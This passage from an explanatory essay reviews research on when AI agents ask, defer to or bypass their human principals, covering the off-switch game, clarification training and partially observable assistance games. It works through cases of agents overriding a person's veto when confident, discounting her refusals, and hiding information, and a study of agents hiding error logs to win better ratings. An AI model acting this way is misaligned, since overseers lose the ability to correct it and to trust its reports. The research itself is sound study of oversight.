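REVOIR thus scored 13 to 15 points higher than the trained policy with about a fifth of the questions. The figure for unseen users is the fairer test, because the agent had already read the seen users' profiles. The examples also account for REVOIR's lead over the agent that always asked. Without them, REVOIR only matched that agent, though with a tenth as many questions. In these results, REVOIR tracked each preference separately, which was the best way of representing its beliefs. When it tracked whole sets of preferences and had no examples, it did no better than ReAct.

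### Asking before or correcting after

Most research on clarification assumes that the conversation ends when the agent acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran the factual questions with users who could correct a wrong answer and let the agent try again. REVOIR includes that possibility in the value of answering now, and it asked about half as many questions as it had without corrections. At its largest word limit, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, and scored slightly higher. For the other methods, questions and corrections together outnumbered the questions they had asked earlier. An agent that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold went from about 4 questions to about 12 questions and corrections combined.

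The same reasoning applies to the old files if the agent can move them to a recycle bin. Suppose the principal loses 2 points if she has to restore them. At p = 0.8, asking first then saves her only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, less than the 0.5 points she loses by being asked, so the agent deletes the files and lets her object. But this assumes she notices the deletion before the bin empties. If she wanted the files and doesn't notice in time, she loses the full 30 points, so deleting without asking is better only if she is at least 98% likely to notice in time.

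She also has to explain what was wrong. REVOIR's simulated users did so whenever they rejected an answer, up to five times. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played the principal while an agent planned things such as delivery routes. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact the agent had missed. A standard simulated user left out the fact in only 7% of replies. An agent that has practised on simulated users may therefore rely too much on being corrected later.

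### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it asked for less clarification when it reasoned for longer. Above the "low" level it asked for very little, and its answers didn't improve consistently. They saw similar trends in two other small models, and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, and little of it to consider whether a question would help.

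A model can settle a hard factual question by reasoning longer, but it can't work out which film the user had in mind that way. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports a related weakness in reasoning models given mathematics problems with a premise or the goal missing. The models asked for the missing information only about 25% of the time, and about 50% when told to ask if they needed to. When the goal was missing, their most common error was to invent one. When they did ask, their questions were mostly about the right gap, so their main difficulty was deciding to ask.

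Instead of guessing or asking, a model can list answers for several interpretations of a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question by listing four productions and their actors, and with some reasoning its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, though the judge didn't penalise length. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to choose among these three options according to penalties it receives as input. It asks when the penalty for extra turns is low, lists several interpretations when the penalty for long answers is low, and makes its best guess when both are high. Listing interpretations works for trivia, but not when an agent must choose between incompatible actions, such as deleting a file or keeping it.

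### Rewarding good questions in training

REVOIR has to simulate many conversations before each decision. CIGAsk, a training method from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tries to build the habit into the model instead. During training the model answers questions about financial tables, passages of text or general knowledge, and may first put questions to a simulated user. Its reward has three parts:

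- a score for how closely its final answer matches the correct one;
- a reward for each clarifying question, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer;
- a bonus of 0.3 for asking when the query is ambiguous, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask then or for asking when the query is clear.

In one example, a user asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for "more context", learns nothing from the reply, and gets the answer wrong. The trained model asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

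On the main test, which used financial tables, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked clarifying questions for 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. The same base model with a ReAct prompt asked more often for clear queries (41%) than ambiguous ones (33%). When trained only to imitate example conversations, it never asked. Removing the bonus and penalty from the full training lowered the rate for ambiguous queries from 87% to 17%. Removing the reward for informative replies lowered it only to 76%, but the model's answers after asking were worse.

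Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so a model that asks about 26% of the clear ones would have sent roughly three in five of its questions to users who had been clear. With a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, it asked about only 3% of the clear queries and still asked about 81% of the ambiguous ones.

The quality of the simulated user also affected what the model learned. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a much smaller model, the trained agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. The smaller simulator's reply fitted the user's real intention in only one of eight cases checked, so useful questions had often earned no reward.

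CIGAsk's bonus depends on whether a query is ambiguous, not on how much harm a mistake would do. Apart from any difference in the final answer's score, a model trained this way has as much incentive to ask about a trivial ambiguity as about one that could cause someone to lose files. Human annotators label which queries are ambiguous, so the model also learns their view of what counts as unclear.

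### The questions an efficient agent skips

An agent that follows the value rule skips questions it expects to be useless, so asking protects the principal only as well as the agent estimates probability and harm. Tang and colleagues tested how well current models pick out the questions that matter. In each of 43 planning tasks, the principal knew facts that were missing from the agent's records, and an optimisation program calculated how much each fact could affect the best plan. Many of the important facts had a "twin" that sounded just as important but changed nothing. For example, one van had to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changed the best routes, while a second van's earlier return time did not.

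Three of the four models tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered before submitting a plan, and 32–41% of the twins. The fourth hardly asked anything. On 58% of the tasks, even the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, submitted a first plan that couldn't be carried out, though it planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts from the start. On most of the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. These agents didn't run an explicit value calculation like REVOIR's, but such a calculation relies on similar models for its probabilities and ratings.

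A one-step calculation would have difficulty valuing one of the missing facts in the van task, a 25-minute limit on rides. The limit made no difference if everything else in the records was right, but it did once the other missing facts were known. An agent that considered each question separately would therefore see no reason to ask about it. REVOIR's results in the kitchen may show a similar problem. Each question carried a penalty of only 0.05 of a percentage point, yet REVOIR stopped after about two, when an agent that knew the preferences scored 7 to 10 points higher. It probably underestimated the value of further answers.

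REVOIR also simulates replies only from users who mean one of the five things it has listed, so it will tend to undervalue a question whose answer the list doesn't cover, such as that the files belong to the principal's sister.

Small errors in the estimates can change whether the agent asks. Suppose it puts p at 0.99 when its evidence supports only 0.8. It then values the question at 0.3 points, less than the 0.5 points of the principal's time that asking would take, so it deletes the files. The question was worth 6 points. Or suppose it correctly puts p at 0.85 but puts the harm from a lost file at 3 points instead of 30. It values the question at 0.45 and again doesn't ask, though the question was worth 4.5. An agent that errs the other way wastes half a point of her time. She will notice needless questions and can complain about them, but she may never learn of a question that the agent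 decided not to ask.

Uncertainty gives an agent less reason to defer when waiting for an answer loses value. In the off-switch game, an agent never gains by bypassing a reliable principal. If waiting for her loses value, the agent gains by bypassing her whenever that loss exceeds Δ, the expected benefit of deferring to her, which happens when it is nearly sure of its plan. She therefore loses her veto when the agent is most confident, even if it is wrong, and an agent that grows more certain as it learns will bypass her more often.

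Designers could compensate by telling the agent that her time is worth less than it is. If they set the cost of a question at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the agent that wrongly believes p is 0.99 will ask, but one that wrongly believes p is 0.999 still won't.

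## When the person's answers are unreliable

The calculations about the old files have mostly assumed that the principal's answer is right by her own interests. Real answers go wrong in different ways, and what an agent can do about an error depends on its source. She may slip, say by clicking "keep" when she meant "delete", and would probably get it right if the agent asked again tomorrow. She may have a consistent bias: perhaps she lost a thesis draft years ago and now refuses every deletion, including the ones that would help her. Or the agent may get conflicting answers, because she says one thing on Monday and another on Thursday, or because a colleague who shares the folder disagrees with her. (She may also lack a fact that the agent has, or the agent may have caused the error by the way it asked, but those are separate problems.)

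### How many slips an agent should tolerate

Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, her error rate, whether or not she needs the files. As before, p is the agent's probability that she needs none of them. If the agent waits for her decision, it gains 10 points when she approves a good deletion and loses 30 when she approves a bad one by mistake, so waiting is worth 10p(1 − ε) − 30(1 − p)ε. Deleting without asking is worth 10p − 30(1 − p). The difference is

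30(1 − p)(1 − ε) − 10pε

The first term is the harm she prevents. The second is the benefit she loses by stopping good deletions. (As before, this applies when p is at least 0.75.)

At p = 0.8 the gain from waiting is 6 − 14ε, so the agent defers as long as her error rate ε is below about 43%. At p = 0.99 the gain is 0.3 − 10.2ε, and the limit falls to about 2.9%.

| Agent's confidence that she needs none of the files | Gain if she never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
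|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 3 | 25% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 2.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.3% |

An agent can have good reason to disregard someone who is right 95% of the time. Suppose it is 99% confident, justifiably, that a person needs nothing in each of 1,000 batches of files. She needs something in 10 of them and nothing in the other 990. With an error rate of 5%, she correctly refuses about 9.5 deletions and mistakenly refuses about 49.5, so 84% of her refusals are mistakes.

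The cutoff is the same for a veto and a question. Past it, an agent has a reason to get around her veto. If the agent asks her a question instead, it can listen to her answer, conclude that she probably made a mistake, and delete the files anyway.

### How often people contradict themselves

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people answer a much harder question. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly over as many as ten sessions in two weeks, with the layout shuffled to make the repetition less noticeable. In the larger study, which had 82 participants, people repeated their usual choice about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86–88% of the time on pairs that divided the participants.

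If a principal answered questions about her files wrongly 13% of the time, an agent would stop deferring to her once it was about 95% confident. But the kidney figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, so they can't simply be applied here. A participant with a fixed prejudice would answer consistently, and one who changed her answer may have improved it on reflection. The study does suggest that a single error rate per person is too simple, because answers were less stable when people found the choice difficult. An agent may well need an answer most in those cases.

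In tests of AI agents, the user's answers are often much more reliable. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps on a person's behalf, a language model plays the user. A manual review of 312 of its replies found only 4 errors (1.3%). An agent that believed every reply would do well on such a test.

Simulated users can also be unrealistically easy to deal with. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, had a language model read conversations in which an agent had failed, then change the simulated user's manner to expose more failures. An automatic judge threw out conversations in which the user departed from the assigned goal or facts. Success rates fell for all 28 combinations of seven agents and four kinds of task, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from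 81.5% to 56.2% on telephone and internet support. The users' goals stayed the same, so the experiment tested how agents cope with difficult people. Mistaken answers would presumably lower the scores further.

### Theorem 2 and the toddler

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" principal, who lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability

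π(U) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>)

The number β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 1, she wrongly stops about 12% of plans worth 2 points, but less than 1% of plans worth 5 points. She stops making mistakes as β approaches 0, and her decisions approach coin flips as β grows without limit.

Their Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

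Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| Pr(correction)

The person corrects the agent when she overrules its best guess, either by stopping a plan it expects to be good or by allowing one it expects to be bad. The second term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U, as with a switch that lightning sometimes trips.

The first term is the value of the connection between her decisions and her interests. The derivative dπ/dU is how much more likely she becomes to allow the plan as it gets slightly better for her, and E[ ] averages this over everything the agent thinks possible. Multiplying by σ² makes her judgement count for more when the agent is less sure. If, on average, she became less likely to allow the plan as it got better for her, the first term would be negative and the agent would never wait.

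The proof starts with the value of waiting, E[π(U) × U], which equals μE[π(U)] + σ²E[dπ/dU] when U is normally distributed. Subtracting the value of the agent's best option without her, which is the larger of μ and 0, gives the formula.

Suppose the agent expects a plan to be worth 2 points, with a standard deviation of 4, and β is 1. The first term is then about 1.3 and the second about 0.65, so Δ is about 0.7 and the agent waits. If the standard deviation is only 1, the terms are about 0.1 and 0.3, so Δ is about −0.2 and the agent acts without her, although she is as reliable as before.

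Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so σ² is small. The toddler would press the button whether or not anything was wrong with the driving, so dπ/dU is close to zero. The switch would therefore have almost no benefit to offset the harm of stopping in traffic. They object because the toddler's reasoning is limited, and note that the objection wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

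When the agent has no uncertainty, σ² is 0 and only the cost remains. Corollary 1 of the same paper states that such an agent finds it optimal to wait only if the principal is perfectly rational. Even then it is indifferent, since it has nothing to learn from her. Benavoli and colleagues show that the slightest cost of sending a message removes this indifference. With that cost, an agent that is certain of her preferences never defers to her, however rational she is.

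In Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game, the agent's belief about U comes from preferences the principal has sent, and the same kind of noise affects both those preferences and her final decision. An error-prone principal's veto is therefore less useful, but her errors also leave the agent less sure of what she wants, which gives it more reason to wait. They prove that the agent may or may not defer to her, depending on the numbers. Some uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient.

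### The overcautious and the indulgent

A noisily rational principal is as likely to stop a plan worth 5 points as to allow one worth −5. A biased principal leans one way. Wängberg and colleagues allow for this by giving her separate error rates for good and bad plans. In their model, waiting is worth

P(good) × P(she allows it if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she allows it if bad) × average loss

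P(bad) is just 1 − P(good), so the formula needs only five numbers. For the files, the gain from waiting compared with deleting becomes

30(1 − p)(1 − ε<sub>bad</sub>) − 10p ε<sub>good</sub>

where ε<sub>bad</sub> is how often she approves a bad deletion and ε<sub>good</sub> is how often she refuses a good one.

This can have the uncomfortable result that an agent bypasses a principal who would stop every harmful deletion but waits for one who would stop only a tenth of them. At p = 0.99, suppose a cautious principal refuses every harmful deletion, but also 5% of the harmless ones. Waiting for her loses about 0.2 points on average, so the agent bypasses her. An indulgent principal approves every harmless deletion and 90% of the harmful ones. Waiting for her gains 0.03 points on average, so the agent waits.

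An agent that knows about a bias can allow for it. A yes from the cautious principal proves that the deletion is safe, because she never approves a bad one. But the agent learns to discount her refusals, which matter most to someone trying to correct it.

Wängberg and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they present it as covering any pattern of errors. The formula multiplies her accuracy on good plans by the average gain, so it assumes that she is no more likely to misjudge a trivial plan than an important one. Suppose half of the good deletions are worth 1 point and half are worth 19, and she wrongly refuses a fifth of the small ones and none of the large ones. Her error rate on good deletions is 10% and the average gain is 10, so the formula puts the loss at 1 point per good deletion. The true loss is 0.1, so an agent that used the formula would defer to her too rarely.

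To fit the principal's errors into standard game theory, Wängberg and colleagues model a principal who chooses wrongly as rationally trying to make things worse for herself. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive and point out that the agent in this model never learns her preferences. Neither objection affects the comparison between the cautious and the indulgent principal, which depends only on the two error rates.

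### Asking again

If errors are independent slips, an agent can make a wrong answer less likely by repeating the question and taking the majority answer. If someone errs 5% of the time and is asked three times, the majority answer is wrong only if she slips at least twice. The probability of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, well under the 2.9% limit at p = 0.99. At that p, waiting for a single answer would lose the agent 0.21 points, while waiting for the majority answer would gain it 0.23.

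The improvement is just as clear in the agent's beliefs. After one refusal, the agent still believes there is an 84% chance that she doesn't need the files. After a second, independent refusal, that probability falls to about 22%, and the agent leaves the files alone.

This assumes that asking carries no penalty. The agent can stop as soon as two answers agree, so it asks about 2.1 questions on average. The gain of 0.23 points outweighs the penalty only if each question subtracts less than about 0.11 points. If each question subtracts half a point, as assumed earlier for an interruption, the agent would delete the files without asking at all.

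Repeating a question doesn't correct an error that the person makes every time. If she mistakes this folder for another with a similar name, she'll make the same mistake all three times. If half of her 5% error rate comes from causes like this, a majority of three answers is still wrong about 2.7% of the time, and asking more times won't bring the rate below 2.5%.

An "are you sure?" prompt is a weak form of repetition for the same reason. In the larger of their two studies, Boerstler and colleagues showed participants a window after every choice that named the patient about to get the kidney and let them go back. Participants went back less than 2% of the time, even on the pairs where 12–14% of their choices differed from their usual one. Whatever had swayed a decision was evidently still affecting them a few seconds later. An agent that counted the confirmation as a second independent answer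 would become much too confident. It would do better to ask again on another day, if the files could wait.

### Asking someone else

Another person may not share the principal's blind spots. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study an agent that can choose which of several "teachers" to question. These are people whose answers differ in reliability and price. The researchers note that well-known projects to train language models on human feedback treated all raters as one person, even though raters and researchers disagreed 23–37% of the time.

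At each step, their agent either acts on what it believes or asks a teacher to compare two options. It decides when and whom to ask by simulating the consequences of each choice several steps ahead. In one simulation, it recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors: one who answered at random, one who was barely better, and one who was almost always right. It earned more than agents that gathered opinions for a fixed period and then stopped, but those agents were at a serious disadvantage because they relied on the barely-better professor. A fairer comparison is with a version of the same agent that got a random professor whenever it asked. This version also earned less, and it typically failed to identify the best conference.

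An agent can sometimes learn more by asking a less reliable teacher. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. A perfect teacher always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly better or far better, so the agent never learns how large the difference is. A teacher who sometimes confuses options of similar value might pick the better one 60% of the time when the gap is small and 95% when it is large, so the agent can estimate the gap from how often she errs. In simulations with 21 teachers, the best strategy was to ask reliable teachers first, to find out which options were better, and then less reliable ones, to find out by how much. The agent learned more accurately this way than by always asking the most reliable teacher.

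An agent needs to know the size of a difference when it has to weigh one thing against another, such as disk space against the risk of losing a file. When it needs only a yes or no about one plan, only the direction of the difference matters, so the more reliable teacher is the better choice.

Both methods rely on knowing how error-prone each teacher is. Barnett and colleagues assume the agent is told this. Freedman and colleagues estimate it from the teachers' comparisons, which is difficult because frequent mistakes and weak preferences can produce the same pattern of answers. If someone picks apples over bananas 60% of the time, she may like apples much more and answer carelessly, or like them slightly more and answer with care. Comparing teachers with one another helps to distinguish these explanations, provided the teachers share preferences.

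An agent that rates people by how well they agree would be vulnerable to a shared bias. If four of five colleagues carry the same misconception, their answers will agree and the fifth will seem unreliable. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the teachers leaves out systematic biases. (An agent that picks its own teachers could also favour those who are likely to say yes, which is a different danger.)

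People can disagree even when they all report their wishes accurately. The principal may want to keep the shared folder, for example, while her colleague wants to empty it. Asking more people, or asking more often, would measure this disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. Freedman and colleagues assume that all the teachers want the same thing, and leave conflicting values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. An agent that treated such a conflict as noise would overrule whichever person it had labelled unreliable.

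### The case for disobedience

Over time, an agent can also compare a principal's answer with everything else she has told it. Suppose she has had it archive fifty batches of tax records, and today she types "delete" for the fifty-first. An agent that had learned from the earlier orders would suspect a mistake instead of simply obeying and deleting the records.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make the general argument for the second agent. In their model, the principal gives an order at every step and the agent decides whether to carry it out. The agent doesn't know how much she cares about each feature of an outcome, but it learns about this from her orders. They prove that an agent that acts on its average estimate of her preferences never does worse, in expectation, than one that always obeys, because it can still choose to obey. The best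 possible agent obeys every order only if she never makes mistakes.

As the agent learns, it comes to follow the person's orders only when they are right. The more mistakes she makes, the more the agent eventually gains by using its own judgment, but it takes longer to reach that point because her orders are worse evidence of what she wants. Milli and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since any agent that improves on her decisions must sometimes disobey her.

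The proof assumes that the agent's model of the person is correct. An agent might represent files only by their age, size and type, when she also cares about who gave them to her. It will then attribute some of her correct orders to carelessness and start to override them. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, agents that lacked features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than an agent that always followed orders. Agents with superfluous features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a purely obedient agent. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

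Milli and colleagues also propose a check that the agent can run on itself:

1. It obeys a fixed number of orders at the start. They used ten.
2. For each of these orders, it looks for preferences that would explain that order taken alone, and tests whether it would have chosen the same action on that basis.
3. If it would have rejected more than a small share of the orders, its model is probably missing something, and it remains obedient.
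4. Otherwise, it begins to use its own judgement.

Ordinary slips mostly don't trigger the alarm. If she orders "delete" by mistake, some possible preferences would still make deletion the best choice, so the agent can explain the order. It can't explain an order only when none of the preferences it can represent would justify it. In simulations, the check improved the results of agents with missing features and didn't harm agents with a correct model. But the agent runs the check only once, so it will miss any gap that doesn't show in the first ten orders.

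The check works for agents that use maximum likelihood, which means adopting the preferences that make her orders most probable. Another advantage of these agents is that they act the same way whatever error rate they assume. Halving both the strength of her preferences and the noise in her choices changes neither the predicted orders nor the ranking of her options. The theoretically best agent also weighs her orders against beliefs it held before the first one, so if it assumes the wrong error rate, it may give her orders the wrong weight and choose the wrong action.

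### More useful, less correctable

An agent that discounts bad answers serves its principal better when its estimates are right, and is harder to correct when they are wrong. In the file example, an agent with p = 0.99 that faces a 5% error rate gains only 0.21 points by overriding her instead of waiting, but it loses 5.3 points if its confidence should have been only 80%. A chance of about 4% that it is this overconfident is enough to make waiting the better policy.

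A well-calibrated agent would already have allowed for that chance, so its overall confidence would have been about 98%. At that level, it waits. Designers therefore have a problem only if they doubt the agent's judgement more than the agent does. Clark similarly says that the case for deference weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident.

Designers could respond by giving the agent a false belief that its principal never errs. By Theorem 1, such an agent would always wait for her, but it would lose the good plans she stopped by mistake and carry out the bad ones she let through. Those mistakes would do modest harm with the files, but could cause a crash in the toddler's car. The agent would need different assumptions about different people. Milli and colleagues want a car to yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child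 switches on manual driving by accident.

They could also make the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this for a product sold to many customers. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but for now should err on the side of obedience because their models of people are bound to be wrong.

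If the agent overrules a principal, she can refuse again. This works if the agent thinks her first refusal was a mistake, because a second refusal is then strong evidence that she meant it. If the agent has instead concluded that she is biased against deleting things, it expects her to refuse every time, so further refusals won't change its mind.

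## When the agent knows things the person does not

A principal can answer carefully and without bias and still be wrong because she lacks information the agent has. For example, an agent that has just read a thousand of her files may know more about them than she remembers.

The original off-switch game leaves this problem out because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the principal knows what the plan is worth to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues keep the same moves and the shared payoff, but assume that each player sees only part of the situation. They also assume that waiting does not reduce the payoff and that the principal is perfectly rational.

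Deferring here means waiting for the person to decide, so an agent that switches itself off has not deferred, because it made the decision without her. Each player follows a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each thing the player might see. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected payoff. This definition amounts to assuming that the players are a team that could have agreed on its policies beforehand.

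### A script for the wrong system

In the paper's smallest example, the principal wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent writes a script in either legacy code, which suits only 1.0, or modern code, which suits only 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the script is worth 0.

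| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails.

If the agent always waits for her answer, she refuses on version 1.0, where the script is worth −1 to her on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, her answers stay the same but the average rises to 1.75, which no other pair of policies beats.

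The agent bypasses her because it can foresee a mistake that she can't avoid, even though she answers as well as anyone could with what she knows. When the code is legacy, she refuses it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Waiting is then worth −0.5 and acting is worth 1, so the incentive to defer, Δ, is −1.5.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observations add nothing to the person's, it is optimal for the agent to always defer to her, even if she is missing important facts. If her observations add nothing to the agent's, the agent never needs to defer.

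It would be natural to expect the agent to wait more often as she learns more. A second version of the example shows that it may wait less. There are now three versions of the operating system and two kinds of code, again all equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, she approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the agent does best by always waiting for her decision. If she can see the whole number, she also approves on 1.1, which is right for code B but wrong for code A, so the agent runs code A without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, though she now decides fewer cases. In some games, taking information away from the agent also makes it wait less.

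### More communication, less deference

The agent could tell her what it knows. Garber and colleagues add a round of free messages before anyone acts, and prove that a larger choice of messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones. If the agent has enough messages to report everything it has seen, it is again optimal for it to always wait. In the first example, it reports the type of code, she approves only when the code suits her system, and the average payoff is 2.

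A channel that can carry only some of what the agent knows may make it defer less. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of drafts, photos or downloads, and only the agent has looked inside. The principal has backed up one of these three kinds of file, or all of them, and only she knows which. Deleting files that she has backed up is worth 5 points. Otherwise she loses 10 points if they are drafts or photos, and 3 if they are downloads, which she can fetch again. If all twelve combinations are equally likely, the best policies are:

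| What the agent can add to its request | What it does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always waits | 1.25 |
| One of two labels | Waits with drafts and photos, deletes downloads without asking | 2 |
| One of three labels | Always waits | 2.5 |

With no labels, she approves only if she has backed up everything. For downloads, asking her is then slightly better than deleting them unasked (1.25 points against 1). With two labels, the agent can tell her "drafts" or "photos", and she can answer correctly about both, but it has no label left for downloads. If it put them under "photos", she would approve when only her photos were safe and refuse when only her downloads were safe. Asking about downloads would then be worth 0.5 points, less than the 1 point for deleting them unasked, so the agent deletes them without asking.

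Garber and colleagues' general result is that in some games, giving the agent more possible messages makes it wait strictly less often in optimal play (Proposition 5.8). Giving the principal fewer possible messages also has this effect in some games (Proposition 5.9).

A designer who wants more deference therefore can't count on getting it by giving the agent a slightly better way to explain itself, or by restricting what the principal tells the agent beforehand. An agent that knows less about the principal won't necessarily consult her more. It may need her message to recognize which plans are worth bringing to her, and without it may drop those plans instead of asking. The propositions show only that such games exist, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often anything similar happens in practice.

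### What goes into the question

A clarifying question is a limited channel of this kind. The agent chooses the wording, the options and the facts to include, and the principal won't read everything the agent knows. In the first example, an agent that always asks "Shall I run the script?" earns 1 point on average, less than if it sometimes acted without asking. If it also states which version the script is for, it earns 2. So a rule that the agent must always ask would lower its average score with the first wording and raise it with the second.

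The fuller question also takes time to read. If each question loses the principal more than 0.5 points, the agent again does better to run legacy code without asking. The agent also has to work out which facts would change her answer, which depends partly on what she already knows.

A question can also fail because the principal doesn't recognise it as a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The grab is worth −840 to the floor operator if the bracket is faulty and +430 if it is sound. She can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so her expected gain is 49 and she would say yes. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot predicts that she would approve anyway, so it makes the grab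 without asking.

If she knew that the robot asks only when something is wrong, the question alone would make her stop it. Even though the robot is only 50% sure that she would want the grab stopped, asking whenever there was a hazard would gain 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 points on average. Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are credible, or rare enough to be informative. If an agent asks about everything, its principal learns to approve without thinking, which makes the agent's warnings less effective.

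Tong's model makes this failure look harder to avoid than it is, because the robot can ask but can't mention the bracket or cancel the grab by itself. Simply telling the operator about the bracket would largely prevent the failure, provided the operator understood and believed the robot.

### Leaving things out to help, or to win approval

An agent can share its principal's goal and still have reasons to hide things from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant whose user wants to install a program and asks for a list of the available versions. The assistant knows which versions work with her other software but has no way to tell her, so it removes the rest from the list. This hides information, but if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the short list is more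 useful to her than the full one. An agent does something similar when it offers its principal a choice between three approaches and leaves out the others.

In a more troubling example, a user is choosing between two computers, neither of which is built for graphics processing. The assistant will later have to choose a computer for her. To learn whether she prefers one built for graphics, it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and observes which she picks. The assistant's only aim is to serve her better, but it is in effect asking a clarifying question that contains a false description.

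Hiding information can also make a decision easier. Suppose one of two settings is better, by either 1 point or 7, and the principal makes more mistakes when the options seem close. She can learn the exact difference from a full manual, or only which setting is better from a summary. With one plausible error rate, she averages about 3.86 points with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. In simulations by Emmons and colleagues, a principal who chose among five products almost at random did best when the assistant hid four of them, effectively choosing for her.

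The first two assistants would have no need to hide anything if they and their users could tell each other what they knew and wanted. Emmons and colleagues prove this for unlimited communication that takes no time or other resources, but caution that real messages take time and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. The proof also doesn't cover a principal who makes the kind of mistakes the summary prevents.

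All these assistants leave things out because the principal ends up better off, but an agent trained on ratings may do so because it impresses her. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study agents whose human raters see only part of their work. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. If the rater assumes that a log without errors probably means the agent never tried that step, a hidden failure earns a better rating than a visible one, so training can favour hiding it.

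Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent earns a better rating by making the rater overestimate its work. More suspicious raters can cause a different problem, overjustification, in which the agent does worse work in order to look better. For example, it might fill the log with details that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what the rater sees, an agent that gets the best possible ratings without doing what is best for the rater must show at least one of these faults. Both faults are defined by comparison with an agent that does what is best for the rater but gets lower ratings.

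An agent that shares the person's goal behaves differently on much the same task. In a version by Emmons and colleagues, an installation fails half the time, and the agent can switch on logging first. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. She won't run it without a log, but with one she runs it only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 points on average. The agent therefore switches logging on, which reveals its own failures.

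An agent can look deferential in a record of questions and answers when it isn't. The agent that runs legacy code without asking has plainly failed to defer. The failure is harder to see when a warehouse robot trained to win approval asks "Shall I fetch the top item?" without mentioning the bracket, then does what the operator says. The robot asked and obeyed, but it got her approval for something she would have forbidden if she had known about the bracket.

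A better communication channel would help only with the honest agent. If it could say which version its script is for, it would do so and go back to asking. The robot that wants approval could already have mentioned the bracket, so a limited channel is not what kept it from doing so.

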